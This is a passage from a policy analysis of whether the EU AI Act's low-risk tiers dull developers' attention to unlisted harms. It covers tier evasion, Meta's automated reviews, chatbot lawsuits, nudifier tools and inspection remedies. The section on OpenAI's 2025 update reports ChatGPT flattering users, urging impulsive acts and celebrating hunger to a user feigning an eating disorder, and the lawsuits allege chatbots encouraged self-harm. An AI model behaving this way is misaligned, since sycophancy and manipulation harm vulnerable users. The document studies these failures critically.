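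A model card is also an imperfect measure of vigilance. A developer might test for misuse and not publish the results, or paste in a standard warning without testing anything.

The gap still suggests a blind spot, but the AI Act's tiers probably did not cause it. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, after Rao and colleagues had collected the cards. Its tiers also classify systems by use, whereas most model cards describe a model that people could build into many systems. Academic researchers, who have no product to classify, also underestimated malicious use, although by less. Malicious use made up 17% of the risks in a large collection drawn from research and industry frameworks.

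The cards are therefore better evidence of $V_0$ than of a label's effect. If developers already pay little attention to misuse, a low-risk label can't reduce their vigilance much, but a duty to look for misuse could increase it a lot. The AI Act creates such a duty only for high-risk systems.

### When developers choose their category

Once the high-risk duties apply, researchers may well find that developers of low-tier systems test less. This could be a selection effect, because developers can influence their tier.

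Suppose there are 100 companies with one product each. Half are careful and test for 40 hours, and the other half are careless and test for 10. All the careless companies manage to get their products into the low tier, along with 20 of the careful ones. The average in the low tier is then

$$\frac{50 \times 10 + 20 \times 40}{70} \approx 19 \text{ hours}$$

compared with 40 hours in the high-risk tier. A survey would find a large gap even though no company had changed its testing.

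*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) catalogues ways companies might practise "avoision" under the AI Act. Avoision is conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. It follows the letter of the law, defeats its purpose and saves the company money. The paper cites estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, so the savings could be large. Large fines for breaking the law give companies a reason to stay within its wording.

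Some of the strategies they describe would take a product outside the Act. A company could add a human who passes on the software's advice, then argue that the system has no real autonomy. It could also wrap an AI model in conventional rule-based software and argue that the result is not an AI system. Other strategies would use the exemptions for research or open-source software, or move a product into a lighter category. For example, a company could present a system for schools as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in education.

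Companies have redesigned products before to change how they are regulated. Yew and colleagues describe how Chrysler designed a 2001-model car so that US environmental rules would treat it as a light truck rather than a passenger car. A company that does this isn't complacent, because it knows exactly which rule it is avoiding.

Yew and colleagues acknowledge that when they wrote, there was little documentation of companies doing this in response to the AI Act. Some of the strategies may also fail, because the European Commission's draft guidelines limit how far a provider can escape the high-risk tier by calling a product general-purpose. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* adds that the provider must describe the purpose consistently across all its materials.

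Describing a system's purpose narrowly could reduce the provider's vigilance as well as change the system's label. A provider's duties depend on the purpose it states, and a customer who changes that purpose can take over the provider's responsibilities. Yew and colleagues point out that this gives providers a reason to be "unimaginative about downstream use cases". The CV company might describe its converter as a tool for formatting documents and avoid asking what recruiters do with the output. The company would have chosen its label, but wanting to keep it would also discourage the company from looking for harm. A study would then have to separate the company's choice of label from the label's effect on its vigilance, even though the two reinforce each other.

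### How often people disagree about the class

Developers have more room to choose a category when honest people can disagree about which one is correct. No known study measures how often companies classify the same system differently, but several small or partial studies suggest that only some systems are easy to classify.

Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, asked five experts in AI ethics to classify two open-source systems. All five considered a tool that ranks CVs to be high-risk. They disagreed about the other system, which outlines organs in medical scans and predicts facts about the patient's body. Three called it high-risk, one called it prohibited, and one could not tell.

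The researchers chose the scan tool because its classification was debatable, so this level of disagreement isn't typical. Missing information may have contributed to the disagreement, since the researchers' software looked for 44 facts relevant to the tool's legal class and found only five in the tool's documentation. None of the experts put the tool in a light tier, so the study isn't evidence that one expert would exempt a system that another thought dangerous.

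Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied people closer to product development. They built an online questionnaire that assigned a risk class, and 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff used it to classify AI systems. Of the 67 who worked without an observer, 21 had difficulty with at least one question. They most often described trouble deciding whether another EU product law required an outside assessment of their system.

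Researchers watched the other 11 participants work. When asked whether their system was intended for a prohibited practice, several considered how somebody might misuse it. This often led them to the wrong class, because the legal question was about intended use. But vigilant developers should think about misuse, and most model cards leave it out. A questionnaire that corrects the error could lead developers to think misuse is irrelevant, unless it asks about misuse separately.

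Each employee classified a different system or their own project, so Schnitzer and colleagues could not calculate a rate of disagreement.

In 2023, while the AI Act was still a draft, appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* classified 18% of the systems in its sample as high-risk and 42% as low-risk. The remaining 40% were unclear, so the share of high-risk systems could have been between 18% and 58%.

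appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* later applied the final Act to 628 German start-ups, using a language model and human reviewers. The reviewers could not classify 69 of them from public descriptions. Among the remaining 559, 25.4% had a high-risk product, 26.3% had only transparency duties and 48.3% were low-risk.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe concludes that the high-risk share is well above the European Commission's 2021 estimate of 5–15%. But the Commission was estimating the share of AI applications, whereas the institute counted a start-up as high-risk if any of its uses was. The start-ups had about 3.9 uses each. If each use had an independent chance $r$ of being high-risk, the share of start-ups with at least one would be

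$$1 - (1-r)^{3.9}$$

This equals 25.4% when $r$ is about 7%, which is within the Commission's range. A start-up's uses are often similar, so the true value of $r$ is probably higher. But the study doesn't show that the Commission was wrong. The reviewers also ignored the Article 6(3) exemption, which would move some of these start-ups into a lighter class.

The reviewers found that small differences in use could change a system's risk class. Software that plans shifts from expected customer numbers might be low-risk, while similar software that considers employees' characteristics could easily be high-risk. The boundary between the two lightest classes, limited and minimal risk, is also unclear. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well software classifies invented scenarios, reports that the choice between them often depends on the choice of keywords.

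Disagreement over how to classify systems makes a label less reliable, but it could help researchers study the label's effect. If a law firm assigns classification work to whichever lawyer is free, and some of its lawyers are stricter than others, two similar products could end up in different tiers by chance. Comparing how their developers test them afterwards would largely avoid the problem of companies choosing their own tier. It would not separate the effect of the label from the effect of the duties that come with it.

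### Meta's automated risk reviews

Companies also create their own tiers. In 2025 Meta changed how it reviews new products and features for risks to privacy, children and public debate. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) describes the change using internal documents.

Human reviewers used to have to approve an update before Meta could release it to billions of users. Under the new system, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies risks and lists the requirements the team must meet. Before launch, the team itself confirms that it has met them. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but not by default. Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

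Meta said it wanted to streamline decisions. It told Allyn and Bond that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human experts for "novel and complex issues". But according to the internal documents, Meta was also considering automated reviews in areas such as AI safety and risks to young people, which suggests a wider change.

Automating reviews of low-risk products could free human reviewers for dangerous ones. Software can also check every update at little cost, whereas human reviewers can get bored when nearly all updates are harmless. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, said that a company that wants both speed and quality will need to use more AI, with humans checking it.

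Critics worry most about the role of the product team. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. The AI system also relies on the team's answers to the questionnaire, so it may not send a project to a human if the team doesn't mention an unusual use.

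*Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, by the American privacy group EPIC, adds that AI can't accurately assess risks that arise from how people and technology interact. This may become less true as AI improves, but a better model would still need accurate information about the product.

In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, according to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025). Most of those laid off had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, reports that Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy and compliance officer for products, said technology could now handle routine processes. If effort had only shifted, Meta would have moved all the reviewers it no longer needed for low-risk products to high-risk ones, and total effort would have stayed the same. Instead, at least some of that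 human effort left risk review altogether.

Protti told Meta employees that the automated process had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". Meta's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) says that the programme finds risks earlier and applies safeguards more consistently. PYMNTS's *Meta Deploys AI to Accelerate and Enhance Risk Review During Product Development* reports that the AI also fills in documents in advance and finds the requirements that apply to a product.

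These are the company's own claims, and no independent comparison of the old and new systems appears to be public. "Compliance outcomes" are also a poor measure of vigilance towards unlisted harms, because a system could become much better at matching products to known requirements without becoming any better at detecting those harms.

Meta may already have better evidence. It told Allyn and Bond that it audits the automated decisions on projects that no human has assessed. If the auditors checked a random sample of low-risk projects for any serious harm, not just missed requirements, they could estimate how often the light review fails. They could then see whether the change had made things worse by comparing the results with a random sample of projects that humans had reviewed under the old system.

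## Harms that appeared in AI systems the law treated lightly

Companies rarely publish audits of their low-risk products, so outsiders learn about serious harm from these products mainly through lawsuits, news reports and occasional accounts by developers. Such harm has come from companion chatbots, an update to ChatGPT, and "nudifier" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. Each fell under light rules or none at the time. But the harm appeared before even the light duties took effect, so it is hard to blame a low-risk label for it.

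### Companion chatbots

The AI Act mainly requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to a machine. In *Risk levels*, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur puts chatbots in the same class as recommendation algorithms and image generators, and writes, "Most of these AI systems pose only a low risk."

That may well be true of most chatbots, but the class includes both a shop's customer-service bot and a companion app that a lonely teenager talks to for hours every night. The Bundesnetzagentur mentions a potential for manipulation, and the Act bans systems that manipulate people on purpose. A companion app could still make a user dependent on it even if no one at the company intended that.

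The disclosure duty stops people from mistaking software for a person. Users of companion apps generally know they are talking to software, so the duty gives them little protection from the software's output.

In October 2024 a mother sued Character Technologies, alleging that its Character.AI app, which lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. Moen (2026) reviewed the court records in *ai chatbot lawsuits*. The company argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred all her claims, and that the app was not a product under liability law. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims go ahead. She was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. She also held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as the alleged lack of age checks.

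The mother and three other families settled and dropped their cases in October 2026. According to Moen, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or injury by then. Because the cases never went to trial, no court established what Character Technologies had tested.

Kentucky's attorney general has also sued Character.ai. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, reports that the complaint alleges chatbots encouraged users to starve or injure themselves in conversations from 2025. The company has since added safety measures, and Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour. On 12 October 2026, the company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for bankruptcy, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds".

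States have also sued OpenAI, first Florida in June 2026 and then eight more on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide, violence and delusions, and giving dangerous medical advice. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents private plaintiffs, announced further suits the same week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. No court had ruled on the state suits by late October.

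The states also object to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app. An age rating is a kind of low-risk label, but it is meant for parents. The states allege that whistleblowers had given OpenAI reason to know of the dangers, and that the company rushed out new models after too little safety testing. They do not argue that the ratings made its staff complacent. If the states are right, commercial pressure explains OpenAI's conduct better than false reassurance does.

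The AI Act is an unlikely cause of any neglect. Both companies are American, most of the suits concern users in North America, and no tiered law in force there had classified chatbots as low-risk. The first mother sued less than three months after the Act entered into force, and the Act's chatbot rules did not apply until August 2026. These cases are therefore evidence about vigilance without any label ($V_0$) and provide little evidence about how a label changes it.

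OpenAI says that in spring 2025 it was already testing how its models answered questions about suicide and health. But delusions and dependence can build up over many conversations, and a test of individual answers could miss them.

The lawsuits give some support to the view that the label hardly matters, because product liability and consumer law applied to these chatbots regardless of their risk tier. But the lawsuits were slow. The first family's case took two years and ended without a finding about what the company should have done.

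### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied by celebrating hunger, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

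No legal tier was involved. The AI Act's transparency duties would not take effect for more than a year, and the gap was in the company's own tests.

| Check before launch | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide | Did not stop the launch |
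| Hands-on expert testing | How the model felt to use | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Sycophancy evaluation | No such launch test existed | None |

OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy for some time, and the company's published guidelines for its models explicitly discourage it, but the company did not test for it before launch. OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

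The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model for replies that got a thumbs-up from users. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This resembles what Paz calls emergent harm.

OpenAI then had to weigh good test results against the testers' unease. It launched the update because users had liked it, and later described the launch as "the wrong call".

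A calculation with invented numbers suggests why. Suppose one update in ten has a serious flaw of this kind. Users like 80% of sound updates and 90% of sycophantic ones, since people tend to enjoy flattery. Expert testers feel uneasy about 10% of sound updates and 50% of flawed ones. If the two signals are otherwise independent, the odds that an update is flawed, given that users like it and testers feel uneasy, are

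$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{0.9}{0.8} \times \frac{0.5}{0.1} = 0.625$$

or a probability of about 38%. The users' approval alone would have left it at 11%, barely above the starting 10%. Approval is almost worthless as evidence against a flaw that makes people approve, so the vague unease of a few testers should have counted for much more.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It responded quickly after launch, but its failure before launch resembles Boeing's, where engineers also raised the right concern and their colleagues decided it did not matter much.

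OpenAI may still have had something like a low-risk label of its own. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but it used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It also expected this update to be "fairly subtle", so it did not announce it proactively. One lesson it reported was that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. Staff who thought of the update as minor may have found the testers' doubts easier to dismiss. However, OpenAI says it went ahead because of the users' approval, and its account does not separate the influence of that approval from that of seeing the update as minor.

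OpenAI writes that many more people had begun to seek deeply personal advice from ChatGPT over the previous year, and that the company had not made this use a primary focus.

Within a week of the rollback, and without an order from any regulator, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. It is less clear whether the changes were enough, since the states that sued in October 2026 cite the sycophancy of some OpenAI models as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged.

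### Nudifier tools

Some apps exist only to make fake nudes, and a general image generator can do the same if its safeguards are weak. Before the 2026 amendment, the AI Act covered both through its rules for synthetic content, which would require providers to mark their output as artificial. That duty had not yet taken effect when fake nudes became a scandal.

Marking an image as fake does little for the woman it depicts if her colleagues have seen it, because the image humiliates her even when they know it is fake. Lawmakers had anticipated fake images, but they wrote the marking duty to keep viewers from being deceived, and it did not address the harm to the person depicted.

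Earlier in 2026, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors. This caused an international outcry, as The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports. There appears to be no detailed public account of what Grok's developer, xAI, had tested beforehand. It would not have been difficult to test for this by uploading a photograph and asking Grok to undress the person in it.

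The EU responded fairly quickly. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states added a ban to the Digital Omnibus in May, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* (2026). The ban took effect on 2 December. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

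The ban covers realistic intimate images, video and audio made without the person's consent, and all AI-generated child sexual abuse material. According to the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider may not sell a system intended to make such material. It also may not sell a system for which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" unless the system has adequate safeguards. The safeguards must demonstrably work against foreseeable misuse, and the provider must correct failures that people report.

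Someone who sells an app that makes fake nude images of strangers knows what it does, so the harm does not come from a lack of vigilance. The light classification mattered because the AI Act did not forbid the product.

Lack of vigilance is a more plausible explanation for general image generators. But the marking duties had not started when the Grok scandal broke, and Rao and colleagues found that developers seldom mentioned malicious use even before the Act existed. Many developers would probably have neglected this misuse even without a regulatory label. The coming duty could still have given them false comfort, if preparing to mark their images made them feel they had dealt with deepfakes, but no evidence from inside the companies supports this so far.

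The classification may have affected officials more. Article 112 of the Act required a regular review of its list of banned practices. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, criticizes lawmakers in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) for rushing the ban through the wrong process when this review was available. The amendment cites "technological and societal developments" since the Act's adoption. A public scandal seems to have done more than the scheduled review to get the harm onto the list, though the review had had little time to work because the Act was less than two years old.

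Enforcement may also lag. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times.

The ban does require vigilance outside the high-risk tier, because a provider of an ordinary image generator can hardly show that its safeguards work without testing them. But this duty covers only the harms named in the ban. The provider has no new reason to check whether people use its product to fake photographs of injuries for insurance claims. If its testers are already busy, it might even move them from such checks to work on complying with the ban.

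### Why the low tiers contain most incidents

Three cases can show that serious harm occurs under light rules, but not how often it occurs. Researchers have tried to find out by sorting reported AI incidents into the Act's tiers.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview* classifies 5% of incidents in the AI Incident Database as prohibited and 26% as high-risk. About 69% fall into the two lower tiers, which might suggest that the Act focuses on the wrong systems.

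The low tiers would contain many incidents even if the Act had sorted systems well, because they contain most systems. Suppose 900 of 1,000 systems are in the low tiers, and one in 100 of those causes an incident, compared with four in 100 of the others. The low tiers then produce nine incidents and the upper tiers four, so the low tiers account for 69% of incidents even though a low-tier system is only a quarter as likely to cause one.

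More generally, if $u$ is the share of systems in the upper tiers, the incident rate of an upper-tier system relative to a low-tier one is

$$\frac{0.31/u}{0.69/(1-u)}$$

Nobody knows $u$, and the result varies a lot even within the European Commission's estimate of 5–15%.

| Share of systems in the upper tiers | Incidents per upper-tier system for each one per low-tier system |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5 |
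| 10% | 4.0 |
| 15% | 2.5 |
| 25% | 1.3 |

The 69% is therefore compatible with tiers that identify dangerous systems very well and with tiers that barely do so.

The figure is also shaky. A language model assigns the tiers, and an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* put 3% of incidents in the prohibited class and 35% in the high-risk class, which would leave 62% for the rest. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) groups news reports into a much larger collection of 54,386 incidents. In tests against expert-reviewed labels, the model used to label them chose the correct tier only 54% of the time. It did far better on simpler questions, such as whether the harm occurred before or after the system's release, where it was right 94% of the time.

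Incidents are hard to sort by tier partly because a system's tier depends mostly on its intended purpose, whereas a news report describes what went wrong. Given a report of a death, a classifier might choose a high tier for a chatbot that the law treats lightly. The law also changes. A fake nude made with an image app would once have counted as a transparency-class incident but may now count as prohibited. The low tiers' share of incidents can therefore fall when lawmakers move a harm to a higher tier, even if the systems left in the low tiers are no safer.

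Counting systems is a poor way to measure exposure anyway. ChatGPT and a little-used recipe bot are one system each, but ChatGPT has vastly more conversations in which something could go wrong. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about self-driving cars, where a count of crashes is not an estimate of risk unless one also knows how far the cars drove. The number of reported incidents in a tier is roughly

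$$N = U \times h \times q$$

where $U$ is how much people use its systems, $h$ is the chance of harm per use, and $q$ is the chance that somebody reports a harm. Only $h$ measures how dangerous the systems are, and the public databases record only $N$.

Companies have to report incidents involving self-driving cars, but there is no such public record for chatbots and image generators. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Chen, Chhun and colleagues, 2026) used self-driving cars as a case study because the required reports make it possible to calculate reliable incident rates by distance travelled.

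The chance that a harm is reported probably also differs between tiers. The Grok images were public, and anyone could see what was wrong with them. A job applicant rejected by a biased ranking system, which is in the high-risk tier, usually never finds out about the bias. This difference would make the low tiers look worse than they are. Harms from companion chatbots, however, are harder to spot, because the conversations are private and a family may not read them until after a death.

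Most of the counted incidents also involve listed harms. The MIT AI Risk Repository lists deepfake video generation as the most common purpose of the systems involved, and a later version of its *AI Incident Tracker* attributes about half of all reported incidents to systems that generate video, voices or images. The Act's drafters knew about synthetic media, even if they underestimated some of the damage it could do. A database that sorts reports into existing categories is poorly suited to finding a harm nobody has named. Zhang and colleagues suggest that incidents labelled "Other" may point to emerging risks, so that category may be a better place to look for unlisted harms than the totals for each tier.

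## How risk tiers could keep attention on unlisted harms

The EU added nudifier tools to the AI Act's list of banned practices only after a public scandal. Lawmakers could keep risk tiers but change the law so that somebody notices the next such harm earlier. The right change depends on why vigilance falls. A complacent team needs a reason to doubt its label, but if a company has moved its testers to the product that inspectors will visit, the law has to give it a reason to move some of them back. No one seems to have tested these remedies on AI developers, so most of the evidence comes from other fields.

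### Minimum duties for every system

The most direct remedy is to require a little work on every system, whatever its tier. A provider might have to accept complaints, record what it did about them, and spend some time before each major release looking for harms that the rules don't list. This would limit effort shifting, because a company could no longer stop testing its low-risk products entirely.

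The AI Act currently leaves unlisted harms to voluntary codes of conduct, which Article 95 requires officials to encourage. These codes can cover harm to vulnerable groups and accessibility for disabled people. A company that followed one might discover, for example, that a blind recruiter could not read the CVs its system had converted.

The main objection is that spreading duties also spreads attention more thinly. If the CV company has three units of testing effort, any effort it must put into the converter is unavailable for the ranker. The effort model shows roughly how much this matters. As before, the ranker's risk is 0.20, and the company trusts a label that puts the converter's risk at 0.01. Suppose the law requires the company to put half a unit into testing the converter.

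| What the law requires for the converter | Missed harm if the label is right | Missed harm if the true risk is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| Half a unit of testing | 0.022 | 0.047 |
| Half a unit of paperwork that finds nothing | 0.026 | 0.066 |

With these invented numbers, half a unit of testing makes things slightly worse if the label is right and much better if it is wrong, so requiring it reduces total harm if more than about one in six labels is wrong. But half a unit of paperwork makes things worse in both cases, as Raposo and Waldman would expect. A minimum duty should therefore require the provider to test something and keep the results, because a duty to have a policy would be much easier to meet with paperwork alone.

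The public might welcome such duties. For *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* (2026), Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues surveyed 1,421 people in Germany, France, Spain and the United States (their methods section gives 1,413) about 48 AI systems. The Act would treat 12 of these as minimal-risk, 26 as high-risk and 10 as prohibited. Each person rated, from 0 to 6, the risk that four randomly chosen systems posed to 13 rights and values, such as health and equal treatment.

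On average, people judged all 48 systems moderately risky. The average gap between minimal-risk and prohibited systems was at most 0.7 points on each of the 13 ratings. Most people wanted some regulation of systems in every class, and they thought the Act's high-risk requirements were nearly as important for minimal-risk systems as for the others.

These answers are weak evidence about where testing would prevent harm. The minimal-risk systems included one that summarises books, and the prohibited ones included one that infers students' emotions during class. People who rate the two groups almost alike may not be able to tell how the risks differ. Lima and colleagues accept this possibility and add that each description was a single line, so people may have imagined several versions of a system and rated it cautiously. The survey is better evidence that users expect somebody to have checked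 a product even when the law doesn't require it.

In an earlier consultation, in 2020, the European Commission asked whether mandatory requirements should apply only to high-risk AI. According to Lima and colleagues, 55% of business respondents agreed, compared with 39% of citizens. Only 406 citizens replied, and they had chosen to take part, so they may not have been typical. The questions probably encouraged agreement, because they presented the Commission's approach as the only option.

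### The AI literacy duty

The AI literacy duty applies to providers in every tier. The Act defines literacy to include awareness of the harm AI can cause, so the duty is the closest thing to a general duty of vigilance in the residual class.

Summaries of the 2026 amendment disagree about whether the duty is still binding, partly because the text changed during negotiations. Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* describes a November 2025 proposal that would have replaced the mandatory duty. In the final text, which Osborne Clarke prints beside the old one, providers still "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy". *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* calls this an "obligation of means", a binding duty to make an effort.

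The European Parliament and Council explain that the stricter duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, could still fine some providers for ignoring the duty. The amendment gives it sole authority over most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it can fine these companies for breaking any provision of the Act that applies to them. For other providers, penalties depend largely on national law.

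Even a strict literacy duty would probably do little about unlisted harms. A course on how language models make things up might help an engineer suspect that the converter misreads diplomas, but she would still lack the time to check. Training addresses a lack of knowledge, but the auditors and radiologists who neglected low-risk items were already well trained.

### Keeping exemptions on the record

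The Commission's proposal to stop registering Article 6(3) exemptions failed, but the final law reduced the information a provider has to publish in the EU's database.

The entry still gives the provider's name, the system's purpose, its status and which of the four exemption conditions the provider relies on. It no longer has to include a summary of the provider's reasons or the countries where the system is on sale. Anyone looking up the CV company's converter would see the company's claim that it performs a narrow procedural task, but not the reasons for that claim.

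In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), nine organisations, including Amnesty International and AlgorithmWatch, welcome the decision to keep registration but criticise the reduced detail in each entry. They argue that without the register, authorities might not have known which companies had exempted themselves, so their right to request documents would have been much less useful. They also say the missing details will make it harder for outsiders to check classifications and to track a system across countries.

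The European Parliament and Council call registration "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability, but say a shorter entry strikes a better balance. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment. A public summary might also add little if companies filled it with standard legal phrases.

The saving is an unconvincing reason, however. Even abolishing registration would have saved each company only about €100, so leaving out two fields must save less. The public also lost the part of the entry most likely to reveal weak reasoning.

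Registration mainly discourages evasion. It may also reduce complacency a little, if people think harder about an argument that the public can read. But it does nothing for the residual class, whose systems never appear in the database.

The penalties could discourage a provider from looking for problems. Under Article 80, an authority that finds a wrongly exempted system must order the provider to correct it, and the provider faces a fine if it doesn't or if it misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk duties. A provider can plausibly claim an honest mistake if it never tested how recruiters use its converter, but not if it tested the converter, found a problem and kept the exemption. Authorities could reduce this incentive by treating a failure to look for problems as evidence of bad faith.

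### Random inspections across tiers

Inspectors rarely have time to check everything. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can visit less than 1% of the about 8 million workplaces it is responsible for, even with help from state agencies, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). If inspectors go only where the known risk is highest, people may mishandle warnings about everything else, as Bhaskar's students seemed to. A regulator could instead reserve some visits for systems drawn at random from every tier.

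This would counter effort shifting by making neglect of a low-risk product more expensive. In the earlier example, the company knew the true risks, 0.20 and 0.05, but a missed harm in the ranker cost it four times as much as one in the converter. Suppose that inspections account for three of those four parts, and that inspectors now make one visit in six to the converter. The two costs become 3.5 and 1.5, and the company's best split is

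$$h_A - h_B = \ln\frac{3.5 \times 0.20}{1.5 \times 0.05} \approx 2.23$$

The converter gets 0.38 units of effort instead of 0.11, and the chance of finding its harm rises from 11% to 32%. The expected missed harm across both products falls from 0.056 to 0.049.

The best evidence that random inspections work comes from California, where the state regulator randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator had not selected. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years, and the researchers found no effect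 on jobs, sales or the survival of firms.

The researchers counted injuries from compensation claims instead of the companies' own safety logs. Inspectors often make a company keep better logs, so recorded injuries can rise just after a visit has made the workplace safer.

The study was not quite a randomised trial, because the researchers did not know which other firms had been in the draw and had to choose a matched comparison group. The US Department of Labor's review therefore rates the study's causal evidence as moderate, though it found that the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

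The larger problem is that these were all dangerous workplaces. A later federal trial has the same limitation, because it covered sites with two to four times the average injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Levine also points out that the California study did not measure how the threat of inspection affects firms that are never inspected. A scheme for low-tier AI would depend heavily on that threat, since inspectors could check only a tiny share of the systems.

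Random inspections can also prevent fewer injuries than targeted ones. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied an OSHA programme that allocated some inspections at random, and found that each random inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, an approach that Black and Baldwin's example of Scatterco and Millco supports. But choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many, so the usual practice of inspecting where the known risk is highest is sensible for familiar harms.

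Targeting works less well for harms that have not yet been recorded. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, inspectors who rely on injury rates visit many compliant firms and miss some bad ones, including firms that under-report injuries and firms whose dangerous conditions have not yet caused grave harm. An unlisted AI harm is like these conditions because there are no past cases to predict it from.

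A random sample of low-tier systems can find such harms and estimate how common they are. Incident databases cannot provide this estimate, and even a rough one would be useful because the low tiers contain most systems. If one low-tier system in 100 had a serious fault that inspectors could recognise, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one such system. A regulator could make most of its visits to high-risk systems and keep perhaps a tenth for random sampling.

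The AI Act would allow part of such a scheme. Article 80 lets authorities check systems that providers have exempted, using the database to find them. Systems in the residual class are harder to inspect. An authority that suspects a system is dangerous can evaluate whether it complies with the Act, but almost none of the Act's requirements apply to residual systems. The Act's procedure for systems that comply but are still dangerous covers only high-risk ones. For residual systems, authorities would have to rely on other product-safety powers, which are better suited to physical danger than to unfair treatment.

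### Labels that expire or reopen

Software can change many times after its provider classifies it. Suppose the CV company updates its converter every two weeks, and one update in 50 changes it enough to make the exemption wrong. The chance that the exemption is still right after a year is

$$0.98^{26} \approx 0.59$$

A label that expired once a year would often be out of date before anyone reviewed it. A better design would combine an expiry date with events that trigger an immediate review, such as a new use, a switch to a more capable model or a serious incident. These reviews should counter complacency, particularly among staff who inherited the label and never saw the reasoning behind it.

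The AI Act requires providers to keep an exemption's register entry up to date, but sets no expiry date for the exemption. Under the 2026 amendment, if a company settles a case by making binding commitments, the AI Office can reopen it when an important fact has changed or when the company gave incomplete information. Lawmakers could allow exemptions to be reopened under the same two conditions.

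Risk tiers would also need a way to move systems to a higher tier. Lima and colleagues note that Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that turn out to be harmless, but no equivalent rule covers unlisted systems that turn out to be dangerous. The Commission can add a use to the list, but that changes the status of every system with that use and can take a long time.

American nuclear regulation has a more developed version of this idea. At the time of Three Mile Island, equipment was either "safety-related" or largely free of checks. In 2004 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted an optional rule, 10 CFR 50.69, that also accounts for how much each item matters in a risk analysis of the whole plant.

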